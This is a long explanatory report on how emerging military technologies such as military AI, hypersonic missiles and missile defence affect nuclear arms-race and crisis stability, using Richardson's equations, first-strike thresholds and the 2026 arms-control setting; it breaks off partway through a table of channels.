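# How Emerging Military Technologies Affect Arms-Race Stability and Crisis Stability

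## What are arms-race stability and crisis stability?

Arms-race stability and crisis stability are two standards for judging the relationship between nuclear-armed rivals. The relationship has arms-race stability when the rivals have no incentive to enlarge or improve their nuclear forces in response to each other. It has crisis stability when no side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Strategists call the two together strategic stability. Incentives only partly determine whether a war happens. Rivals can have incentives to build up their forces or strike first for years without fighting, and an accident or a misread signal can start a war even between rivals that have neither incentive.

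The terms come from Cold War debates about bombers and missiles. They matter again because new technologies such as AI, hypersonic missiles and anti-satellite weapons may change what a military can find, hide or destroy, and therefore its reasons to build more weapons or fire first.

### Deterrence by retaliation

No state can reliably stop a large nuclear attack once the missiles are in the air, so nuclear-armed states try to prevent one by threatening to retaliate. This is called deterrence by retaliation. The threat is credible only if the state has second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Some of its weapons must survive, someone with the authority to order their use must be alive, and the order must reach the forces. A disarming strike is a first strike meant to remove this capability by destroying the opponent's nuclear forces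 before the opponent can use them.

The size of an arsenal is a poor guide to how well it deters. A thousand bombers on a few known airfields may deter less than one submarine that nobody can find. Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025), in *Deterring or Spiralling?*, list five ways to secure a second strike. A state can build more weapons than an attacker could destroy in one attack, conceal them, keep them moving, or harden the silos that hold them. It can also loosen central control over launch, so that an attack on the leadership does not prevent retaliation. Ellison and colleagues hold that no second strike is invulnerable.

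Two rivals are mutually vulnerable when both have a secure second strike, because each can destroy the other and neither can prevent it. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this greatly reduces the risk of war between great powers, because nobody can win. But leaders do not like being vulnerable. According to Ellison and colleagues, they turn to damage limitation, which means missile defences, weapons that can hit the enemy's nuclear forces, or both. A government may want these purely as insurance, but its rival has to consider that a missile defence too thin to stop a full attack might cope well with the few missiles left after a disarming strike.

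Much of this theory is deduction. Nobody has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so it has never had a decisive test. Military officers have no more experience of nuclear war than civilian strategists do, a point that Alain Enthoven, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, reportedly made to a general who pulled rank on him.

### How stability became an aim of arms control

In the 1950s, Albert Wohlstetter and other analysts at RAND worked out that a surprise attack could destroy much of the American bomber force on the ground, so having nuclear weapons did not guarantee being able to retaliate with them. The economist Thomas Schelling explained how this vulnerability can make two opponents' fears reinforce each other even if neither wants a fight. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he imagined a householder with a gun who goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar with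 a gun. Both would prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other is thinking the same.

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Schelling and Morton Halperin treated arms control as military cooperation between potential enemies, meant to make war less likely, less destructive if it happened, and less costly to prepare for. They saw disarmament as one possible means to these ends, but not always the best one. Cutting two arsenals to a few missiles each could make things worse, because a cheat or a surprise attacker would have so few missiles to destroy.

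The programme implied that each side benefits when the other side's retaliatory force is safe, which many soldiers found perverse. An opponent who is confident of being able to retaliate has no reason to strike first. By the same reasoning, defending one's own cities can provoke the other side, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting their defences against ballistic missiles. Crisis stability grew out of the first of Schelling and Halperin's aims. Arms-race stability has more to do with the costs of preparing for war and the suspicion that an arms race creates.

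### Narrow and wide meanings

The definitions above cover only nuclear forces. *Negative Multiplicity* (Favaro, Renic and Kühn, 2022) applies this narrow sense to two pairs of rivals, the United States with Russia and the United States with China. Other authors use the terms more broadly, to include arms races in drones or software, and crisis instability wherever a state gains by being first to use force of any kind. Ellison and colleagues prefer the term "deterrence stability" for the peacetime half of the problem, and they take seriously the argument that conventional weapons could come to have nuclear-scale effects.

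Whether a technology damages crisis stability can depend on which definition is used. Suppose a cheap drone makes border skirmishes more common. That alone damages crisis stability in the wide sense, but it does so in the narrow sense only if the skirmishes give somebody a reason to use nuclear weapons first, which has to be argued separately. Favaro and colleagues define crisis stability in nuclear terms, but they blur the two senses when they say that weapons which comply better with humanitarian rules could reduce it by making leaders readier to use conventional force. Under their definition, that follows only if the conventional fighting then adds to the pressure for nuclear use.

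### When the two pull apart

A weapon can improve one kind of stability while worsening the other. Mobile missiles are the standard example, and some invented numbers help show why.

If a state keeps 100 missiles in silos and its opponent knows where every silo is, the opponent can hope to destroy them all with 200 warheads, two per silo. In a crisis, the state then has to consider firing the missiles before it loses them. Suppose the state instead puts the missiles on trucks scattered over 30,000 square kilometres, about the area of Belgium. If one warhead wrecks any truck within three kilometres, it covers roughly 28 square kilometres, so the opponent needs more than 1,000 warheads to cover the whole area. Crisis stability improves because the state can wait without expecting to lose its missiles.

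The opponent may accept this, as Schelling and Halperin hoped. It may also try to regain its old advantage, either by building the 1,000 warheads or by buying satellites, radars and software good enough to locate each truck to within three kilometres at the moment the warhead arrives, in which case 100 warheads would be enough. Either response gives the trucks' owner a reason to add more. A change that improved crisis stability has then started an arms race, and if the sensors become good enough, the improvement in crisis stability is lost as well.

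China's build-up appears to be an example of the same loop. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, estimates that the arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to 620 now. Since 2020 China has built some 320 new silos and fielded new road-mobile and submarine-launched missiles. Drawing on Chinese-language sources, Zhang concludes that China's main motive was fear that its old, small force would not survive American weapons aimed at it and American missile defences. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that nuclear advocates in the United States are already citing China's deployments as a reason to put more warheads on existing launchers, return empty launchers to service and develop new shorter-range weapons.

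Some American officials and analysts dispute Zhang's reading of China's motive. They think China wants parity, or a force that can coerce its neighbours. Warhead counts cannot settle this, because a state would build for a while whether it sought safety or leverage. Washington's uncertainty about the motive is enough to sustain the loop, whichever view is right.

### Humanitarian principles

The same technologies also raise the question of whether a military can use them lawfully and decently in war. Humanitarian principles are the legal and moral limits on force, which states have written down mainly in the Hague and Geneva Conventions. Four of these principles recur in debates about new weapons.

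- **Distinction:** attackers must aim only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precaution:** those who plan and carry out attacks must take constant care to spare civilians, for instance by verifying targets and choosing the less harmful means.
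- **The ban on unnecessary suffering:** no one may use weapons that injure combatants more severely than the military purpose requires.

These limits and nuclear stability affect each other. A nuclear war would harm civilians on a scale no other failure could match, and violating the limits can also weaken stability. Favaro and colleagues point to Ukraine, where Russian crimes against civilians gave Western leaders a strong motive to send more military aid, which may have raised the risk of a wider war between Russia and NATO.

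### The twelve technologies

Favaro and colleagues use "emerging technology" to mean one that is not yet mature or not yet widely used but that people expect to have a major effect on international peace and security. They listed twelve such technologies for 30 experts to score, and the list is a convenient overview of the field.

| Technology | What it covers |
|---|---|
| AI for C4ISR | Software that sifts intelligence, gives early warning, runs quick simulations and recommends courses of action. C4ISR stands for command, control, communications, computers, intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance: the systems by which a military sees, decides and gives orders |
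| AI for weapons and effects | Systems that track, select or strike targets, and software that helps people choose targets |
| AI for cyber operations | Tools that find and exploit flaws in computer systems, or that detect and repel such attacks, far faster than people can |
| AI for information warfare | Convincing fake video, sound and text, and tools for exposing them |
| Quantum technology for hardening and exploiting systems | Computers that could break common forms of encryption, and new encryption that could withstand them |
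| Quantum technology for C4ISR | Quantum sensing, imaging and computing that could help a military find and identify targets |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Missiles, beams or manoeuvring spacecraft that disable or destroy satellites |
| Hypersonic weapons | Missiles and gliders that manoeuvre inside the atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound |
| Directed-energy weapons | Lasers, microwaves and particle beams for use against people, equipment, drones or missiles |
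| Physical human enhancement | Exoskeletons, drugs, implants or genetic changes that increase strength, endurance or tolerance of pain |
| Cognitive human enhancement | Drugs, brain interfaces or genetic changes that improve memory, attention or decision-making |
| Synthetic biology | The deliberate design or alteration of biological components, systems or organisms, which could include new pathogens |

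AI appears four times because its effect depends on how it is used. Software that helps an officer recognise a false alarm may share most of its code with software that helps a missile find a mobile launcher, but the first makes a crisis more stable and the second makes it less stable.

Some of the other technologies are only loosely "emerging". Both superpowers tested anti-satellite weapons during the Cold War. Ordinary ballistic missiles have long travelled faster than most hypersonic weapons, which are new in that they can manoeuvre at such speeds within the atmosphere. Russia has moved past the experimental stage with hypersonic weapons. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists the Avangard hypersonic glider among the systems replacing Russia's Soviet-era nuclear forces, and reports that Russia has fired the conventional version of another hypersonic missile, the Oreshnik,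 at Ukraine.

### The nuclear setting in late 2026

These technologies are arriving as the treaties that limited nuclear competition end. New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, according to the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 while promising to respect the caps, according to PBS's *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year. President Trump turned the offer down, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) noted that no legally binding limit applied to the two arsenals for the first time in many decades. The public also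 lost the official figures that both governments had declared under the treaty, and Kristensen and Korda now have to work without them.

No replacement is in sight. On November 19, 2026, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it does not limit any weapon. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) adds that the leaders gave no time frame, and that China has always refused three-way reductions, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than the other two. The next day, the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were as yet no grounds for early three-way disarmament talks, according to *Рябков* (2026) by the Russian state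 outlet RT. In December, Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that the United States still had no negotiations under way with either Russia or China. The association campaigns for disarmament and is hardly a neutral judge of the summit, but Ryabkov's remark supports it on this point.

The broader Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is also in trouble. Under the treaty, most states renounce nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers agree to pursue disarmament. Its members hold a conference about every five years to review progress. The latest ended on May 22, 2026, and was the third in a row to end without an agreed final document. According to Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, the chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, but members still could not agree on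 it.

Kristensen and Korda estimate that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. They explain that the total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired. Military stockpiles, the warheads available for use, held about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year before. Part of that increase comes from a new assessment of Russia's forces rather than new production. Some 2,100 to 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, were on missiles at high alert.

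China's nuclear arsenal is growing fastest, though estimates of its size are rough. Kristensen and Korda give about 620 warheads for January, while *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives about 600 in July. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which SIPRI points out would still be only about a quarter of either the Russian or the American stockpile. President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026, and Britain has raised the ceiling on its own. India's stockpile has probably grown slightly. North Korea has perhaps 60 warheads and is speeding up production of the material for more.

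The United States is also planning a national missile defence, Golden Dome, estimated to cost $1.2 trillion. Zhang expects the final size of China's force to depend heavily on what the United States builds in missile defences and in weapons that can strike nuclear forces.

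## How can a new technology speed up or slow down an arms race?

Zhang expects American missile defences to help determine the size of China's arsenal, which is a claim about how strongly one state reacts to another. The British physicist Lewis Fry Richardson described such reactions with a pair of equations, and much of the mathematical work on arms races still starts from them.

### Richardson's model

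If x and y are the arms of two rival states, the equations give the rate at which each changes over time, written dx/dt and dy/dt:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The reaction coefficients k and l measure how strongly each state responds to the other's arms. The cost coefficients α and β measure how much the expense of its own arms restrains each state. The grievances g and h represent every reason to arm that would remain if the rival had no weapons. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*, a set of university lecture notes, shows that the two states' arms levels settle at a steady balance if αβ is larger than kl and move away from it if αβ is smaller.

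Suppose the two states are alike, each with a cost coefficient of 1 a year and a grievance of 10. The balance is then 10 divided by (1 − k), so it depends only on the reaction coefficient, k.

| Reaction coefficient | Each side's arms at the balance | Each side's arms after five years, starting from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 39 |
| 1.0 | no balance | 50 |
| 1.1 | no balance | 65 |

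If the reaction is exactly 1, each side adds 10 a year forever, and above 1 the additions grow every year. Raising the reaction from 0.5 to 0.9 less than doubles it but makes the balance five times as high. The last column shows how hard it would be to tell these races apart while they were under way. After five years, the race that will stop at 100 has reached 39, and the one that will never stop has reached 50.

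A third rival makes a balance harder to reach, which is discouraging for the United States, Russia and China. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, points out that every pair among three countries can be stable while the three together are not. With a reaction coefficient of 0.6, two of the states above would settle at 25 each. If a third joins and each reacts to both others, the combined reaction is 1.2 and there is no balance.

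Richardson tested the model on the years before the First World War. The combined defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary rose from £199 million in 1909 to £289 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the points lay almost on a straight line, and its slope implied that each side's reaction to the other's spending outweighed the restraining effect of cost. But he had only four points. Smith also notes that spending can grow exponentially because of politics inside each country, or because both sides are responding to a third party.

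Richardson's model leaves out budget limits, planning ahead and the decision to go to war. Richardson said it described "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Smith reports that most surveys of the statistical work find little evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers. In the original equations, states also react at once. *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries* (2026) adds a reaction time to a more elaborate version, in which a long enough delay can turn a steady balance into recurring cycles of arming.

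The equations are therefore more useful for asking whether a new technology changes how strongly rivals react, what arms cost them, what grievances they have, or how long they take to respond. Analysts should not use them to forecast a country's arsenal.

### What makes rivals build faster

An effective weapon gives the other side a reason to develop a countermeasure. Soviet-made anti-aircraft missiles shot down American bombers over Vietnam and inflicted heavy losses on the Israeli air force in 1973. According to Ellison and colleagues, a Pentagon advisory board warned in 1974 that Soviet air defences would probably keep NATO aircraft away from many targets in Eastern Europe. The United States responded by developing the F-117, the first true stealth aircraft, whose flat surfaces reduced its radar reflection. In 1999, air defences over Yugoslavia hit two F-117s and brought one down.

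The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that an arms race is less likely to end in war when states compete to build better weapons than when they compete to build up larger forces. A new weapon makes existing ones less valuable, which gives the side that was behind a fresh start, and replacing one design with another strains a society less than adding more and more soldiers and guns. His argument is less reassuring when the new weapon threatens the other side's ability to retaliate, because a fresh start does little for a state that fears a disarming strike.

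Software makes it harder for a state to keep its reaction in proportion to a rival's arms. A satellite can count silos, but it can't show whether a drone's latest update lets it recognise twice as many targets. Biological research poses a similar problem, since defensive and offensive work can look alike from outside. Planners guess high because they would rather waste money than risk losing a war. In the worked example, if both states have a true reaction coefficient of 0.5 but each overestimates the other's arms by 80 percent, they behave as if the coefficient were 0.9. They end up with 100 each instead of 20, although neither has become more hostile. The loss of inspections and official figures under New START also encourages overestimates. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (Rider, 2013) offers some statistical support for this mechanism, finding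 that races are most likely where the stakes are high and uncertainty is great, as in territorial rivalries or a new leader's first years.

Some governments also fear that whoever gets a technology first will keep the lead permanently. This fear is strongest about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best people at every kind of mental work. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents the reasoning of those who want to race as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Racing gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back.

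Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They argue that racing raises the risk of catastrophe even for the winner, that the winner may not be able to dominate the loser, and that each side can influence whether the other races. If they are right, the dilemma disappears for governments that accept their argument, but others will race anyway.

Civilian industry can lower the cost of an arms race, because armies can cheaply buy chips, cameras and AI models that companies have already paid to develop for ordinary customers. A small saving can matter a great deal when rivals are already reacting strongly to each other. With a reaction coefficient of 0.9, lowering the cost coefficient from 1 to 0.95 doubles the balance from 100 to 200. But a technology that anyone can buy is unlikely to give either side a lasting lead, which should reduce the fear of coming second. Perry World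 House adds that militaries absorb AI slowly, and that the standards and tests for commercial technology are already partly public, so an agreement can refer to them without exposing secrets.

Domestic interests can sustain a build-up even when the rival does little to provoke it. Ellison and colleagues note that military and intelligence officials consistently describe the threat as getting worse, and that governments may build weapons partly to please the arms industry. AI companies also appeal to international rivalry to defend their interests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite OpenAI's argument that rules on using copyrighted material would hurt the United States in its race with China.

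How threatening a build-up looks also depends on whether the technology favours attack or defence. The usual view is that when attack has the advantage, a state that arms itself alarms its neighbours even if it only wants protection. Trager (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, challenges this with a formal model in which a greater offensive advantage leads to better outcomes under certain conditions. The usual view is still a reasonable starting point, though it doesn't always hold.

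### What slows them down

A state with forces that can survive an attack has less reason to match every weapon its rival adds. If 50 missiles on hidden submarines are enough to deter, they remain enough when the rival expands from 500 warheads to 1,000, provided the rival still can't find the submarines. In Richardson's model of arms races, survivable forces lower the reaction coefficient, which measures how strongly a state responds to its rival's arms. Better monitoring also helps slow a race by reducing how much a state overestimates its rival's forces. When satellites let a state count its rival's silos, its own generals have a harder time claiming a missile gap that doesn't exist.

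Rivals can become more willing to accept arms limits when neither has a clear lead. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, includes a comparison of two attempts at nuclear control. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, because it saw the plan as a way to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable and both wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

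But Hatz also describes a model of technology races in which closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. The two findings are compatible because parity helps most when neither side expects a breakthrough. States with similar arsenals give up little by freezing them. When two states are level in a race for a lasting lead, however, each has a good chance of winning and a strong temptation to cut corners.

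### Missile defence from 1972 to Golden Dome

The history of missile defence over sixty years shows most of these mechanisms at work. In the 1960s the Soviet Union began to build interceptors around Moscow, and the United States worked on its own defences. To get past Soviet defences, American engineers developed a missile carrying several warheads, each aimed at a different target, so that the defence had more than one warhead to intercept per launch. The US Air Force also wanted such missiles because they would let it cover more targets without buying more missiles. The first entered service in 1970, and the Soviet Union had its own by the mid-1970s.

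The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defended sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site each. Ellison and colleagues cite the treaty as evidence that arms control can slow a cycle of measure and countermeasure, even though it required persuading a rival to give up something that looks purely defensive.

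The treaty slowed only half of the spiral, because it didn't limit multiple warheads. These had been a countermeasure to missile defence, but by then they could also be used to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. Suppose each side has 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on each missile. If one side aims two warheads at each silo, it needs only 20 missiles to destroy all 100 of the other side's missiles, along with their 1,000 warheads. Both countries' strategic warhead numbers kept rising into the 1980s.

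In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. His administration argued that the country needed new defences against nuclear blackmail by a "rogue state" such as North Korea, Iran or Iraq. The United States later installed 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California. If it takes four interceptors to be reasonably sure of stopping one warhead, they could stop 11, and Russia has well over a thousand warheads on long-range missiles. Russian planners had less reason to worry about these interceptors than about what the United States might build later without a treaty to limit it.

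In March 2018 President Putin presented a set of new delivery systems and called them Russia's answer to the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Besides the Avangard glider, they included Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile with enough range to fly around defences, and Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that avoids them by staying under water. Putin's explanation is plausible but also convenient. Soviet designers had started work on gliders in the 1980s, when President Reagan was planning a missile shield, so the research was a response to earlier American plans for missile defence.

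President Trump announced the Golden Dome missile defense plan in January 2025. It includes interceptors in orbit, which would hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to have the system working by the end of his term. The estimate of $1.2 trillion is almost seven times his figure.

Orbital interceptors are expensive partly because each one spends most of its time out of range of the missiles it is meant to hit. If one in twenty is within reach of a launch site at any moment, a rival who adds 100 missiles there forces the United States to add 2,000 interceptors to have one shot at each. Adding missiles is therefore an obvious and fairly cheap reply for China and Russia. They also have to start early, because silos and submarines take years to build, so Golden Dome could lead them to enlarge their arsenals even if it never works.

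### Do arms races lead to war?

Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, said that the arms race had made war inevitable. The 1930s seemed to show the opposite. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, the problem then was that Britain, France and the United States failed to outgun Germany and Japan. Political scientists have tried to settle whether arms races cause wars by counting cases.

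*Arms Races and Escalation* (Wallace, 1979) covers 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, Wallace multiplied the smoothed growth rates of the two sides' military spending, so the result was high only if both had been arming fast. War followed 23 of the 28 disputes that came after an arms race, but only 3 of the other 71.

Those numbers overstated the link between arms races and war. Critics objected that Wallace had split the world wars into many separate disputes, so a couple of events supplied much of his evidence. Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and the index and tried to replicate the result with major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He found no apparent relationship between mutual build-ups and escalation to war. Only 25 percent of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and almost 77 percent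 of the wars came without one.

Sample then reran the test in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), using measures devised by Wallace's critics and several sets of disputes. The link between arms races and war was positive and statistically significant every time, even without the contested cases from the world wars. With Diehl's measure, 14 of the 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of the other 204 (8 percent).

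All three studies started from disputes, where deterrence had already failed, so they could not show whether arms races had prevented other disputes. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005) addressed this in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* by identifying arms races among rival states from 1816 to 1993, whether or not a dispute followed. They found more disputes and more wars after arms races, and no sign that the races deterred anyone.

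By contrast, *Military Spending and War* (Benmelech and Monteiro, 2025) found that higher military spending had no effect on the risk of conflict in the short run, using data on 161 countries over 75 years. Ten years after a 12 percent increase in spending, the risk was about 2 percent lower than average, in relative terms. However, the study measured all military spending, including build-ups that no rival matched, and most of the reduction was in the risk of civil war. Its analysis of pairs of countries found no significant effect on direct conflict between them.

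The earlier studies therefore remain the better guide to arms races themselves. Disputes between states in an arms race seem about three times as likely to become wars as other disputes, though about three-quarters of them still end without one. It is much less clear how much of the added risk the race itself causes, because states that expect to fight each other also have reason to arm. Most of the cases involve conventional weapons, so the numbers are hard to apply to nuclear rivals.

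An arms race that makes war more likely may still be the right choice for a state. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that the test is whether building up is the state's best way to protect itself, even counting the war it might provoke. The dangerous races are those a state enters when its situation doesn't require more arms. In *Fear Factor* (2024), Glaser explains why this is hard to judge. The standard response to a greedy rival is to build up military advantages and show resolve, but an insecure rival may see the same measures as a threat. Glaser's test is sound, but when a rival's motives are disputed, as China's are, it often can't be applied with confidence until years later.

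### Is there an AI arms race?

Most scholars who have considered the question say that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race. According to Hatz, their main reason is that AI is a general-purpose technology, so a country may want better AI simply to improve its hospitals and factories. But they accept that the wider competition could include an arms race in military AI.

Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. He was more worried that belief in a race would lead militaries to skimp on testing and field unsafe systems.

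Spending has since become easier to see, at least on the American side. The Pentagon's 2026 budget request gave autonomous systems their own section for the first time, with $13.4 billion, a little over 1 percent of the total. That is a large sum, but less than a state would spend if it had staked its security on winning a race. More strikingly, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone efforts, with a target of beginning operations by October 2027, according to an internal memo that DefenseScoop reported in December 2026. Armed forces don't usually create a command for something they regard as an experiment. Chinese military doctrine has treated "intelligentised" warfare, meaning war fought with AI throughout, as the next stage of conflict since well before these changes.

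American political language suggests a race more strongly than the budgets do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan, which has "Winning the Race" in its title. They nevertheless concluded in 2025 that a race to AGI had not yet begun, because they count it as a race only when a state makes its decisions mainly to beat the others.

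Militaries are clearly building up their AI, and an arms race is plausible, but nobody has shown that each side is building because of the other. China doesn't publish comparable figures for its military AI, so researchers can't plot one side's spending against the other's the way Richardson did for 1909 to 1913. Even good figures would leave out much of what matters. A budget shows only what a military has bought, but Perry World House argues that the advantage comes mostly from working a technology into training, doctrine and routine.

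## When does a new technology give a state a reason to strike first?

A new weapon can make a crisis more dangerous even if it leaves two arsenals the same size. The danger depends on how the weapon changes the losses a government expects if it strikes first and if it waits.

### The threshold for striking first

Let C1 be the cost to a state of a war in which it strikes first, and C2 the cost of a war in which the other side does. If there is no war, the cost is 0. In a crisis, the government thinks the other side will strike with probability p. By striking first it loses C1 for certain, and by waiting it expects to lose p × C2. Striking first is the cheaper course when

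p > C1/C2

With costs of 80 and 100, the threshold is 0.8, so the government would have to be fairly sure that an attack was coming before it had a reason to strike first. Suppose a new technology lets it destroy more of the opponent's weapons before they can be fired, which cuts C1 to 40 and the threshold to 0.4. The government now has a reason to strike on a suspicion that would not have justified a strike before, even though it is no more aggressive and a war would still be a catastrophe.

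The same technology also raises the opponent's C2, its cost of being struck first. If the opponent's costs were also 80 and 100, and its C2 rises to 160, its threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.5, so one side's purchase gives both sides more reason to strike first.

Setting a state's loss without nuclear war at 0 is reasonable in peacetime, but not when the state is losing a conventional war. If it will lose W even without nuclear war, the threshold becomes (C1 − W)/(C2 − W). With the original values of C1 = 80 and C2 = 100, a W of 60 gives a threshold of 0.5. If W rises above 80, the state does better by striking even when it is certain that the other side will not.

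### Fear that feeds on itself

The probability p depends partly on what the other side fears. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), Schelling examined whether each side's fear of the other's fear could have a "multiplier" effect on a small initial chance of attack, even if both sides were rational.

The multiplier could work as follows. Suppose each government initially puts the chance of attack at 0.1, then repeatedly revises its estimate to 0.1 plus 0.8 times the estimate it attributes to the other. Its estimate rises to 0.18, then 0.24, and eventually settles at 0.5. If the threshold for striking first is 0.8, both governments are badly frightened but neither attacks. If a new technology has lowered the threshold to 0.4, their fear of each other leads to war.

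Fear need not build up in this way if each side knows the other's costs. Suppose both thresholds are 0.4, and each side has a 0.1 chance of attacking by accident or out of madness. If each expects the other to attack only in those cases, p stays at 0.1 and both wait, but if each expects the other to attack deliberately, p is 1 and both attack. Two rational governments could end up in either position depending on what they expect of each other, so a technology that makes a rival's intentions harder to read can be dangerous even if it destroys nothing.

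### Kent and Thaler's index

Glenn Kent, a retired air force general at RAND, thought that in a crisis each side would weigh what it would lose by striking first against the risk of being struck first. Cold War planners usually judged American nuclear forces by asking whether the Soviet Union would be worse off attacking the United States than leaving things as they were, which Kent considered the wrong question for a crisis. In 1989 he and David Thaler turned the comparison he preferred into an index of "first-strike stability," which he describes in his RAND memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (2008).

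They defined each side's cost as

C = D(own) + 0.3 × (1 − D(other))

where D is the share of a country's population, industry, leadership and other valued assets that the war destroys. A side therefore loses mainly by suffering damage, but also, at a discount, by failing to inflict it. The index is C1/C2 for the United States multiplied by C1/C2 for the Soviet Union. It is 1 when neither side gains anything by going first and 0 when either could do so at no cost. Each ratio is the threshold derived above, so the index is the two thresholds multiplied together.

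The table works through two invented cases in which the two sides are alike.

| Forces | Damage to the side that strikes first | Damage to the side struck first | C1 | C2 | C1/C2 | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly survivable | 70% | 80% | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Mostly vulnerable | 40% | 80% | 0.46 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.22 |

Some of the results were awkward for people on all sides of the nuclear debate. Putting forces on alert, which most people regard as a step towards war, improved the index, because submarines at sea and missiles out of their garrisons are harder to destroy. Arms cuts could lower it. *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) had already concluded that the types of weapons and how they were based mattered more than their number. Even some cheating on treaties could be stabilising, since the other side cannot target missiles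 it cannot locate, though Kent and his colleagues decided not to emphasise this result.

Kent and Thaler (1990) later applied the method to missile defence in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*. They found that a thin defence could deal with accidental launches and attacks by third countries without undermining stability, but that the first phase of the planned American system seemed to go beyond that level.

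The index does not include p. Kent left out stress, ambiguous information and misjudgments of the enemy's intentions because he did not think anyone could quantify them. He treated first-strike stability as only one part of crisis stability. Multiplying the ratios also hides which side has an incentive to strike first. An index of 0.36 could mean that both sides have a threshold of 0.6, or that one has a threshold of 0.36 and the other has nothing to gain by going first.

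Kent's RAND colleague Paul Davis thought analysts gave force posture too much weight. Davis (1989), in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking*, wrote short scenarios that ended in a first strike and examined the reasoning that led to it. Most of that reasoning involved desperation and fatalism. A leader decides that total war is inevitable and imminent, or that going first offers the only chance of survival, however small. Davis also pointed out that neither superpower could save itself even by striking first. If so, a leader might see little difference between the two rows of the table, since the country is ruined in both.

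The index also assumes one massive attack followed by retaliation, so it is of little use for analysing a state that fires a single nuclear weapon to stop a conventional defeat. In *Impact of a Reduced Nuclear Weapons Stockpile on Strategic Stability*, Chrzanowski (1991) accepted that models of this type cover only a narrow class of problems, and thought their main lesson, the importance of basing forces where they can survive, was self-evident. The index is still a useful check on the claim that some weapon is "destabilising", because whoever makes the claim must specify whose costs change and by how much.

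### How technology changes the calculation

Technology can affect the decision to strike through at least six channels, and each of them can work in either direction.

| Channel | How it can encourage a first strike | How it can discourage one |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect of a disarming strike | Better sensors and more accurate weapons make the rival's nuclear forces look easy to destroy | Decoys, jamming and false data leave an attacker unsure that it has found them all |
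| Damage to command | Cyberattacks or strikes on satellites could cut leaders off from their forces | Secure networks and spare links make it more likely that an order to retaliate gets through |
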